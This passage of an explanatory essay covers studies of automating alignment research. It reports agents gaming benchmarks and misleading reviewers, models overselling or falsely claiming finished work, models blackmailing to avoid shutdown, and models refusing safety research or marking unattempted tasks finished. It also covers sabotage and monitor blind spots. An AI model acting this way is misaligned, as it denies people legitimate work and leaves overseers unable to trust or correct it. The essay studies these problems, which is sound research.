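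- prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, the study used an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five others, running Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or using benchmark data. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code before each run, and a separate evaluator scored the trained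 model.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the study calculated a "closed fraction" for each of them:

closed fraction = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The formula resembles PGR, but its upper end is a perfect score rather than a well-taught model's score. On one hallucination benchmark the untrained model scored 0.577, so a method that raised it to about 0.789 would close half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose one method closes 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of the three gaps, and another closes 0.3 of each. The first has the higher ordinary average, 0.33 to 0.30, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 0.30 to 0.20. If a method leaves one benchmark unimproved, its score is zero.

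The study aimed to prevent agents from raising the score with a trick that works on only one benchmark, and it confirmed that this can happen. A team that tried to improve a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three teams that each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark also made progress on their own benchmark and almost none on the others. Some of their methods scored well by making the model refuse harmless requests too, and a separate check rejected those methods.

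The agents did much better with several benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains varied a lot, with the best method closing 82% of the gap for deception and 26.4% for sycophancy.

Some of that progress may have been limited to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also had an automated auditor talk to the trained models in scenarios it invented and rate their worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 2.5, and the winner 2.1. For deception, the mid-leaderboard method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The audit therefore detected little improvement from the middle of the leaderboard to the top, although Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each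 of two failures and do not treat this as a firm result.

All ten reported methods also made the model worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. An agent that makes a model safer but somewhat worse at following instructions has done only part of the job. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following, but its tests were too short to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

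Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had already written a paper about at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 per hour in model use, compared with $150 per hour for a researcher.

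The human researchers, however, never saw how their ideas performed. The authors implemented and scored each idea, while the agents read their results and tried again. Human researchers normally work that way too, so the contest compared the humans' first attempts with the outcome of the agents' long search. The authors do not treat it as a direct comparison, and they note that frontier-lab researchers with more time and stronger incentives might have had better ideas.

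Choosing the top-scoring method added a further bias. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, and scores are noisy. If all 150 were equally good and their scores scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high by luck alone. The human ideas gained less from luck because there were only about four per failure and the authors trained each with three random seeds. The held-out benchmarks were not used to choose the leaderboard's top method, so the finding that the methods work is much better supported than the finding that they beat people.

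The two studies differ on whether agents need humans to choose their starting points. In the weak-to-strong study, different starting points helped a great deal. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began from a human researcher's idea with 30 runs that chose their own, and found no difference. In a separate test on jailbreaks, they gave five agents five different human ideas. These agents explored more widely at first, but after about 20 methods they had converged on the same family of techniques as the other agents. One possible reason is that agents in both conditions had read the same literature survey, so the human idea added little. Humans still chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, which is a large part of what Leike put outside ordinary engineering. The agents could decide what to try next when they could quickly check against a score whether they were right.

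The agents often tried what the literature recommends. Of the methods for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. In two further runs, agents could test only ideas that another model judged surprising. One of the resulting methods did much better in the audit than the winner from the ordinary runs, and the other did worse.

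After the runs, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods and flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating, which the study excluded. Some fell into more than one category. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and according to the study, the agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

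Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a model close to commercial quality, where the weak-to-strong method had failed. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could write training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an audit score of 65%, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent had been optimising against this same audit, which covered only those ten failures, so the result does not show that Sonnet 5 could replace the rest of the company's alignment training.

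### The capabilities side

Both studies show that general-purpose agents can do scored alignment research tasks. Neither tested the same agents on capabilities research, so they can't show whether an agent that is good at one is good at the other. Other researchers have tested agents on capabilities research, but under different conditions.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a small pretrained language model and ten hours on one GPU to improve the model's performance on a benchmark, such as one for competition mathematics. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions the models' developers had trained. Here, too, agents cheated, some by training on the test questions and others by downloading the developer's finished model instead of training their own.

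*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results on the same benchmark. Starting from Qwen3-4B, Opus 4.8 reached 30.77% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.48%. The untrained model scored 4.52% and the developer's version 44.81%. On a scale like the one in the alignment studies, Opus 4.8 closed (30.77 − 4.52) / (44.81 − 4.52) = 0.65 of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's version.

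| | Agent | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues (weak-to-strong supervision) | Opus 4.6 | The weak teacher's performance | The student after training on correct labels | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues (ten alignment failures) | Opus 4.8 | The untrained model | A perfect score on every benchmark | 0.82 for deception, 0.26 for sycophancy |
| *TrainExplorer* (capability benchmarks) | Opus 4.8 | The untrained model | The developer's finished model | 0.65 |

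We can't conclude from the last two rows that Opus 4.8 is better at capabilities research than at fixing sycophancy, or worse at it than at fixing deception. A perfect score is harder to reach than the developer's own result. The alignment figures also combine benchmarks with a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average, and they come from teams of five agents that could test about 150 methods. Results depend heavily on the task too, with scores of 0.82 and 0.26 in the same study. Following one model family over time doesn't help either, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 worked on different alignment problems.

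### A study that would compare them

Researchers could build a proper comparison from existing parts, since Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues have published their code. In the environment with ten failures, the agent has to improve the safety benchmarks, and the evaluator rejects methods that damage knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. An experimenter could reverse this, so that the agent has to improve those three abilities and the evaluator rejects methods that make the model more deceptive or sycophantic. The starting models, the 30 minutes of training, the number of attempts and the ban on copying from a stronger model could stay the same.

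The scores would still not be directly comparable, because 30 minutes of training may improve honesty more easily than mathematics. The experimenter should therefore compare agents with one another on each task, and check whether those that do best on the alignment tasks also do best on the capabilities tasks. This requires many models from several developers. The analysis must also account for newer models being better at nearly everything, which could make the two sets of scores correlate even if the tasks required different skills. Height and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren in the same way, because both increase with age.

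One way to write down the comparison is to split each agent's score on a task into parts:

score = difficulty of the task + general research ability × how much the task depends on it + the agent's extra ability in that field + noise

The same-skills view predicts that the extra ability in a field will be close to zero for every agent. To judge what counts as close, the study needs several tasks from each field, because even two tasks from the same field will rank the agents somewhat differently. If an alignment task and a capabilities task rank the agents no more differently than two capabilities tasks do, there is no sign of a separate alignment skill, at least among tasks with scores.

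*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) does something similar for a different question, whether models that are good at carrying out a task are also good at working out what the user wants. On two sets of tasks, 39% of the differences between models could not be explained by their ability to do the work. The evidence that this unexplained part was separate was clear on one set and borderline on the other. The paper also checked whether this part ranked the models similarly across domains, and it did. A study of research skills would need the same check, because an unexplained difference that changes from task to task could be an accident of those tasks.

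Noise can also make one skill look like two. If agents' scores change a lot from run to run, their scores in the two fields will be only loosely correlated, even if both depend on the same ability. A score's consistency is called its reliability and ranges from 0 to 1. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a perfect correlation would show up as only about 0.65. Each agent therefore has to repeat each task several times. Some existing results don't meet this standard. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their set-up to see which mattered, they ran each condition once and called the result suggestive.

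Even a high correlation would show only that today's models tend to have both skills, perhaps because their developers train them on similar material. The same-skills view makes the stronger claim that gaining one ability brings the other with it. An experimenter could test this by training a model further on capabilities tasks only and checking whether it improves on alignment tasks more than an identical model without the extra training. The reverse experiment would show whether a company can improve a model's alignment research without improving its capabilities research.

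Human researchers should also do both kinds of task, with the same time and access to scores as the agents. Otherwise, if every agent beats experts at capabilities research but loses to them at alignment research, a ranking of agents would miss the gap. If such a gap appeared, the experimenter would still have to rule out that the agents were holding back on alignment tasks.

All of these tasks would come with a benchmark, so the study would mostly cover the group of tasks that Leike expected the rest of machine learning to automate. For the other group, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records of a completed research project and comparing how well it continues the work with how well the original researchers did. It also suggests testing agents on problems solved after a model's knowledge cutoff, so that the model cannot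 have read the answers in training. An experimenter could collect such records from both alignment and capabilities projects, stop each one at the point where the team had to choose its next experiment, and let the agent choose. But if the agent picks an experiment the team never tried, there is no result to compare it with.

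## Judging work whose success cannot be measured

Some people accept that alignment and capabilities research take much the same skills but still expect AI to automate capabilities research first, because its results are easier to check. Ease of checking is a property of the task, not of the researcher's goals or skills, so the same-skills argument leaves it out. If it matters enough, an AI could have every skill that alignment research needs, and the people in charge could still be unable to tell its good work from its bad work or train it to do better.

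### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task has clear criteria of success, so experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it. Proving a stated theorem and writing code for a specified experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and experts may disagree about the result. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike gave the examples of judging which chatbot reply is less offensive and whether an AI agent harmed anyone over a long series of actions. Such questions may well have right answers, but nobody has access to them. Companies can still pay people to judge most such cases, but Leike expects that to stop working at some point.

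Fuzziness alone is a small problem. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses, so a company can train a model on their answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, is about what it calls hard-to-supervise tasks, meaning fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

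Adding judges does not correct a mistake they all share. Suppose nine judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 90% of the time, and a larger panel would do better. But if all nine rely on the same false assumption, the majority is no better than any one of them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. Asking more physicists would not have helped. It took Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 to change their minds.

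Crisp tasks often have fuzzy ones inside them. An agent that attacks a model to provoke bad behaviour either succeeds or fails, but it also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the result. Pfau makes the same point about programming in *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, where a model constantly decides what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to mention. Most of these decisions probably matter little, but a reviewer cannot know in advance which ones do, and does not have time to check them all.

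Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research does. A capabilities researcher can usually measure the property in question by training a model and running a benchmark, then change something and try again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model will do something harmful once it is in use, and has to rely on stand-ins such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, or signals from inside the network. Even when one of these gives a clear result, the researcher has to judge what it implies about the model that will be deployed.

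### Improving a number, normal science and conceptual research

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, a researcher tries to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts the next piece of internet text. Capabilities research has a great deal of this, and alignment research has some, including both agent experiments in the previous section.

Carlsmith calls the second kind normal science. Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an interpretation fits the other data, and what to try next, and they cannot answer these questions with a single number. Scientists have still reached a lot of agreement. Carlsmith credits experiments, which keep correcting people's ideas, and mathematics, which provides strong ways to check arguments. Fields that lack one of these are shakier. Economists, for example, often cannot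 run controlled experiments, and theoretical physicists struggle to settle disputes that lead to no testable prediction.

A lot of alignment research is normal science in this sense. Researchers have found, for instance, that a model trained to write insecure code becomes misaligned in other ways, and anyone with a similar model can repeat the experiment and vary it. Carlsmith thinks such work has some advantages over other sciences, because researchers can examine the inside of a model and run experiments at computer speed. These experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments.

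The third kind is conceptual research, in which experiments and proofs help little, so people have to think and argue without ever seeing the answer. Philosophy is the standard example. In alignment, it includes working out what an agent is, criticising plans for overseeing systems that nobody has built, and deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. People disagree about such questions for a very long time, so Carlsmith worries most about automating this kind of research.

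This definition classifies research by how it can be evaluated, regardless of how much thinking it takes. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. A question can also change category simply because it becomes testable. Discussions of whether a model might deceive its trainers used to be almost entirely theoretical, but researchers can now run experiments on some of the hypotheses.

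The definition separates two objections to the same-skills view. One is that alignment takes a special kind of thinking. The other, at issue here, would hold even if the thinking were the same. Capabilities researchers also need conceptual insight, but they usually find out fairly soon whether an insight was good, while alignment researchers often don't. Carlsmith wrote in April 2025 that the best models were already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, so lack of ability may not be the problem.

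The more conceptual research alignment needs, the more serious the objection is. Some people told Carlsmith that conceptual research was basically the only kind that matters, and others that it was basically irrelevant. Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a good deal of it, but is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP will mainly take more of the empirical work people already do, just as building an AI that can do physics might not require much new physics. Even then, someone has to judge from the combined evidence whether the MVP is safe to use, and Carlsmith grants that this is partly conceptual.

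### Feedback that is both direct and safe

Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains the difference between alignment and capabilities research by the feedback each gets. Researchers can test a drug on patients, which is very informative but may kill them, or on cells in a dish, which is safe but may not predict what happens in patients. Most fields have a range of tests between these extremes, and the question is whether any are both fairly direct and fairly safe.

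Griffin thinks capabilities research can measure its success without doing harm. A company that wants AI to do profitable work can make its tests more and more like real business, accepting more financial and legal risk as it goes. Even fuzzy tasks eventually lead to something measurable. It's hard to grade a document about company culture, but the company can see its profits, and a good idea for improving a model sooner or later raises its benchmark scores. Griffin does not claim that improving AI in this way is safe, since the result could be a misaligned system.

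The most direct test of a method for aligning superintelligence would be to build a superintelligence with it and see what happens. If the method failed, there might be no chance to correct it. The safest substitute is to ask whether the research looks good to human evaluators, but a model that learns to produce research that looks good may not produce research that is right. Griffin argues that automated alignment could fail even though the problem has a solution, if there is no usable test between these two and the gap between the fields lasts while AI improves itself.

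Many alignment failures in today's models can be seen and corrected without a catastrophe. If a chatbot flatters its users, for example, the company can notice and retrain it. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports such a success at Anthropic, where Leike works. Early 2025 models from several companies were willing to blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with fairly simple training data, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in its tests.

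Leike also calls this aligning models "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand their output. Once they can't, improving a test score would be like optimising for an exam that nobody can look at or fully trust. Griffin's argument is therefore weakest for current models and strongest for the later ones that people hope automated researchers will help to align.

### How honest work can mislead

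Bowkis and colleagues examine this problem in a research programme like the one OpenAI planned in 2023, in which each AI agent works with humans to align the next, more capable one. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

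Bowkis and colleagues ask what happens if the agents have no hidden plan, the research seems to succeed, and the assessment is wrong. They set aside two other ways the programme could fail. The agent could be scheming and sabotage the research, or people might fail to find a way to align the next agent, but then they would at least know that and could hold back.

The argument starts from two judgements that every such assessment requires. Researchers have to decide how much the stand-in tests reveal about real behaviour, and how to combine many uncertain results into one estimate. People probably make systematic mistakes in both. If developers then train agents on human verdicts about such work, they reward the agents for making the same mistakes, whether or not the agents intend to. Human reviewers who later check the research overlook these mistakes because they share the judges' blind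 spots. In most sciences a later experiment would expose the error, but here the next real test may be the deployment of a misaligned system.

Human researchers also make undetected errors and want their reviewers' approval, but a model can be trained directly on the reviewers' verdicts. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors that reviewers can spot and 20 that they can't, and that this training removes 95 of the 100 and none of the 20. The reviewers now find only 5 errors and may conclude that the reports are nearly clean, although 25 errors remain and they can't spot 20 of them.

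AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test would learn from the name that it was being tested for scheming. Reviewers could easily fix this once they noticed it. But models can recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they could also recognise a test from clues that no human reviewer would check for.

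People who have to review many AI research papers quickly will catch less in each one. Some solutions may also rest on arguments that humans can't follow. And agents will probably begin to design the measures of success as well as improve their scores on them. Agents found ways around PGR, a measure that people invented, and the human researchers noticed. A flaw in a measure that an agent invented might escape notice and affect all the research that relied on it.

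Current models do misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, writes that AIs often oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. But people caught these errors, so they are weak evidence of how many errors people miss. Bowkis and colleagues have no measurement of that for either human or AI research. AI could also make some errors easier to find, since agents can repeat every experiment in a paper with little effort.

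Readers who know that AI research contains hidden errors could also trust it less. That would protect them from overconfidence but make progress slower. If people learned only as much from a thousand AI papers as from ten careful human ones, automation would have added far less than one would expect from the number of papers.

### Ten tests with one blind spot

Even if every paper is correct, people can combine the papers wrongly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned. Researchers put it through ten tests. An aligned model passes every test, while a misaligned one passes each test half the time. The new model passes all ten. If p is the probability that a misaligned model would do that, Bayes' rule gives

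probability of misalignment = (0.1 × p) / (0.1 × p + 0.9)

If the tests are independent, p is (1/2)^10, or about 0.001, and the probability of misalignment falls from 10% to about 0.011%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a blind spot, so that a misaligned model would pass every one of them. Then p = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001, which is about 0.101. The probability of misalignment is now about 1.1%, or one in 90, which is a hundred times higher than before even though the model's results are the same.

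A reviewer who looked at the tests one at a time would hardly notice the effect of the possible blind spot, which raises a misaligned model's chance of passing any single test from 50% to 55%. Even after a hundred tests of the same kind, the probability of misalignment is still about 1.1%, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the case in which the tests cannot detect anything. One more test that did not share the blind spot would cut that probability to about 0.6%.

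The final figure also depends heavily on the chance of a shared blind spot, which nobody can measure. The figure is about 0.12% if that chance is 1%, and about 3.2% if it is 30%. Two careful assessors could agree on every test result and still reach figures that differ by a factor of more than 25.

Such a blind spot could come from a shared theory. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, the idea that a trained model behaves like a character it learned from its training text. If the idea is wrong, all ten papers may fail. A blind spot could also come from the agents, since copies of one model have the same weights and training data, or from the human reviewers, who share habits of thought. Pfau argues that science corrects itself largely because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. He says a field would lose this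 protection if its work came from one model or a few closely related ones.

Checking pairs of papers for a common weakness is not enough to find every such connection. Suppose two fair coins are tossed. Knowing the first result, the second result, or whether they match doesn't help you guess either of the other two, but knowing any two gives you the third. Groups of papers can be connected in the same way. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes doubtful.

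An assessor could try to avoid the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent picks them, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues mention a technique from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which would help with the dependencies people know about.

### When shared skills come apart

This matters for the view that alignment and capabilities research require the same skills, because developers train models on tasks they can grade. Training makes a model better at a task when someone can check the answers, but if human judges are systematically wrong, it may mostly make the model better at convincing them. A model could therefore become excellent at capabilities research but merely persuasive at the parts of alignment research that nobody can grade.

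People don't learn research entirely from work that is easy to grade. A physicist who moves from a field with quick experiments to one with slow ones brings habits of doubt and a sense of what would count as evidence. If engineers who move into alignment do good work there, that is evidence that the skills are the same in people. It is much weaker evidence that an AI has all of those skills, because the AI may have learned only the ones that were easy to grade.

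Both alignment and capabilities research include work that people can check and work that they can't, just as both include engineering and everything else in Leike's division. A model with this weakness should therefore also do badly at the fuzzy parts of capabilities research. The same-skills view could then be right that the two fields involve similar tasks, but it would still be wrong to conclude that only motivation remains, because alignment research has more of the tasks that the model does badly.

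Whether an AI that is good at checkable tasks will also be good at fuzzy ones depends on generalisation, meaning how well what a model learns on some tasks carries over to others. Some people expect training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to produce good judgement everywhere, and they point out that models already write well, even though writing is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people are good judges of writing, so developers could train models on it directly, and that models' success at writing is therefore no evidence about tasks that people judge badly.

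A developer could train a model on a checkable task that is as close as possible to the real one. For instance, to get a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest, the developer could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't really measure honesty, the model learns to predict something else. The developer would also need a way to judge the experiments the model designs to find out whether the training had worked.

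The direct evidence is thin. Leike writes that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve models on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He guesses that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable answers were ones where thinking longer doesn't help. If so, the problem was the available tasks, and it would still be open whether models can learn this kind of judgement. However, Claude has passed the research brainstorming interview of Anthropic's alignment team since Sonnet 3.7. Human interviewers set the pass mark, though, so Bowkis and colleagues would treat this kind of verdict with caution.

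### Whether evaluation can catch up

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that nearly everyone who wants to automate difficult work has this problem. A company that wants AI to design products, plan a business strategy or find a cure for cancer also has to judge ideas when it may take years to learn whether they work. Capabilities researchers can have the problem too. A model asked for an overall plan for building AGI may return one that flatters the developer's mistaken ideas and so fails. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to find better ways to evaluate fuzzy work, and alignment researchers could use the results.

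Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. When a training run fails because of a bad idea, the company can try again, but a company that misjudges a dangerous model may not get a second attempt. The commercial solutions may also come too late, because companies may automate AI research first and turn to biology only when their models are much more powerful and more likely to scheme. A method that works for biology might also do little for conceptual research, since biologists can run experiments.

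Leike instead answers the objection by reducing how much alignment research has to be fuzzy. Researchers can already measure progress in some areas, for example with PGR or automated audits. When a model's research judgement is weak, people can let it try many things, keep the interesting findings, and have it replicate those several times. Leike adds that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of the time Anthropic's team spends on alignment research.

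These measures would make research faster, but they are less good at removing the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. If copies of the same model repeat an experiment, they will expose a lucky result but probably not a false assumption that they all share. The time a decision takes is also a poor guide to its importance, because an hour spent choosing the wrong thing to measure can waste a thousand hours of good engineering.

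The most ambitious reply is that AI can help solve the evaluation problem itself. Carlsmith thinks AI will learn to do empirical alignment research comparatively early, because people can check it. He thinks huge amounts of this work could then make people better at judging the rest of alignment research. Agents could test a debate method, for instance, by having one AI argue for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, and seeing which convinces a judge who doesn't know the answer. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can recover those results with the model's help. For conceptual work, they could write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes and find out which methods help people notice the mistakes.

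Agents could study generalisation in a similar way. If people can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three, the agents can train a model on level one and measure how well it does on level two. The result gives some evidence about level three. That evidence is worthless if the model is deliberately manipulating the results. Otherwise, it depends on the step from level two to three being like the step from one to two.

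Most of the better oversight methods break a hard question into easier ones, but some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is to the new one. Breaking up the question still helps if people answer the smaller questions more reliably than the large one. Combining the answers is harder. In the original form of debate, the steps combine like the steps of a proof, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another, as in the ten tests. Correlation has also caused problems in practice. Africa mentions that Google DeepMind's research on debate went slowly despite a very strong team, partly because the juries that judged the debates made errors that were too similar.

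Irving and Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate alignment research by combining experiments with mathematical theory. Its founders say automated alignment research must be possible if AGI is, though perhaps not in time. They want theory because it provides a second way to reject false results. In the example above, if five of the ten tests came from one method and five from another, and each method had its own 10% chance of a blind spot, the probability of misalignment after ten passes would be about 0.18% instead of 1.1%. Theory also has fuzzy parts. AI systems have become very good at proving clearly stated theorems, but according to Resolution the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions.

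When people can't judge a piece of research, they can still ask how it was produced. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. Similarly, a manager who can find accidental bugs but not deliberately hidden ones can still rely on an employee's code if there is good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. Researchers usually have such reasons to trust their colleagues, but fewer reasons to trust an AI. Good evidence that a model is honestly doing its best would therefore make its uncheckable work more credible, though it would not expose mistakes that both the model and its reviewers believe.

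## Testing whether a model is willing to do alignment research

When nobody can grade a piece of alignment research, people have to rely partly on evidence that the model was honestly trying. Evaluators can look for it by giving a model research it might have a reason to sabotage and watching what it does. If alignment and capabilities research require the same skills, this test matters more for the milestone than any test of research ability.

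The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published two such studies in April 2026. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that companies already use models for research, and that a model may have learned to protect its own abilities, or those of its successors, even when this conflicts with its purpose. Such a model could weaken the safeguards of future systems while appearing to help. AISI considers it much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than what it can do.

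### A simulated job at an AI company

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, with the usual tools of a coding agent. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the result of every command the assistant ran.

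The team built the simulation on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that lets one model test another. In standard Petri, the testing model sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or returned obviously fake results, so the team worked out how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, handles its tools and instructions, and imitated that.

In every scenario the assistant had to improve, change or monitor the behaviour of some AI model. The researchers varied four things:

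- the purpose of the research, which was either a safety aim, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or less likely to report wrongdoing without good grounds, or an ordinary aim, such as better mathematics
- the method, such as writing training examples, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor
- whether the assistant was working on itself or on a different model
- whether it worked alone or with a user

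Purpose and method vary separately, so an assistant might write training examples either to reduce a model's self-preservation or to improve its mathematics. But the safety purposes are more provocative, because Souly and colleagues chose ones that had already drawn unusual reactions from Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of the Opus 4.5 preview. Many of these projects remove a trait from a model, such as its readiness to report wrongdoing. An assistant that objects to them might have no objection to weak-to-strong supervision or to work on prompt injection.

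### No confirmed sabotage, but many refusals

A language model read the transcripts, using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each scenario, and flagged a small share of them. People then reviewed some of the flagged transcripts and judged all the ones they reviewed to be false alarms. In most of these, the assistant's work was less than ideal but it gave a reasonable justification. The team could not completely rule out sabotage, but thought the assistants had probably misunderstood the scenario.

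This review could correct the grader's false alarms but not its misses, because people did not look for sabotage in the transcripts that the grader had passed. The grader was also hard to tune because the researchers had no confirmed cases of sabotage. Evaluators can avoid this problem by including models known to sabotage. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three agents that sabotaged overtly and did not flag two harmless models. This is encouraging for detecting overt sabotage, but the test covered only five cases and is little evidence that the method would catch a careful saboteur.

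Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help at all, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. AISI measured refusals again when it tested Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the figures in the Opus 4.6 system card, its report on the model's abilities and safety. Sonnet 4.5 refused safety research tasks in 62% of interactions, Opus 4.5 in 60% and Opus 4.6 in 26%.

A refusal rate depends on whether it counts every attempt or only the final outcome. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, the model playing the user could rewind the conversation and try another approach when the assistant refused or suspected a test. An assistant that refused three times and then helped had a 75% refusal rate across attempts. They recorded this average and the final outcome separately. A researcher who is happy to rephrase a request cares mainly about the final outcome, while a company that starts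 thousands of unattended tasks cares more about the average.

The purpose of the research made the biggest difference. The two models that refused often did so far more for safety projects than for ordinary ones. Whether the assistant was working on itself made no difference overall. If these models had been protecting themselves, they would probably have refused more often when the project would change them, so this is weak evidence against that motive. It is weak because an assistant that improves a different model may still suspect that the other model will replace it.

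The test caused some refusals of ordinary projects. The researchers had instructed the model playing the user to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made a harmless task sound worrying. For example, it turned a project on mathematics into one on teaching models to solve students' homework. When the researchers removed the instruction, Sonnet 4.5 refused less, but the Opus 4.5 preview refused slightly more.

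The assistants refused for three main reasons. Sometimes they objected to the research itself, arguing that a model's self-preservation is sometimes legitimate, or that models should be able to report wrongdoing when they think it appropriate. When they were working on their own training, they sometimes said that people should approve and oversee it. And sometimes they thought a change was too far-reaching because it would directly affect models or training data in use. They might then offer recommendations and leave the change to people.

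Refusals also happened outside the simulation, though rarely. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help an AISI researcher format descriptions of these same scenarios, objecting to research involving deception or harmful abilities. In another project, it refused to help until a researcher wrote a file of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered, and the Opus 4.5 preview refused even with that file.

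### Refusal and sabotage

If a model openly refuses a task, the person who asked knows that the work is not done and can explain, rephrase, or give the job to somebody else. If the model sabotages the task, people believe the result and build on it. For example, an alignment team whose assistant sabotages one of ten safety tests thinks it has ten working tests when it has only nine.

The line is less clear when a model works alone. In the simulation, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often marked a task as finished without attempting it. Automatic notices then prompted them to continue, and after two or three of these they sometimes reconsidered whether the task was really harmful and did it. Marking an unattempted task as finished is a clumsy refusal if a person reads the model's explanation, but if the only check is a program that looks for the "finished" mark, nobody learns that the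 work wasn't done.

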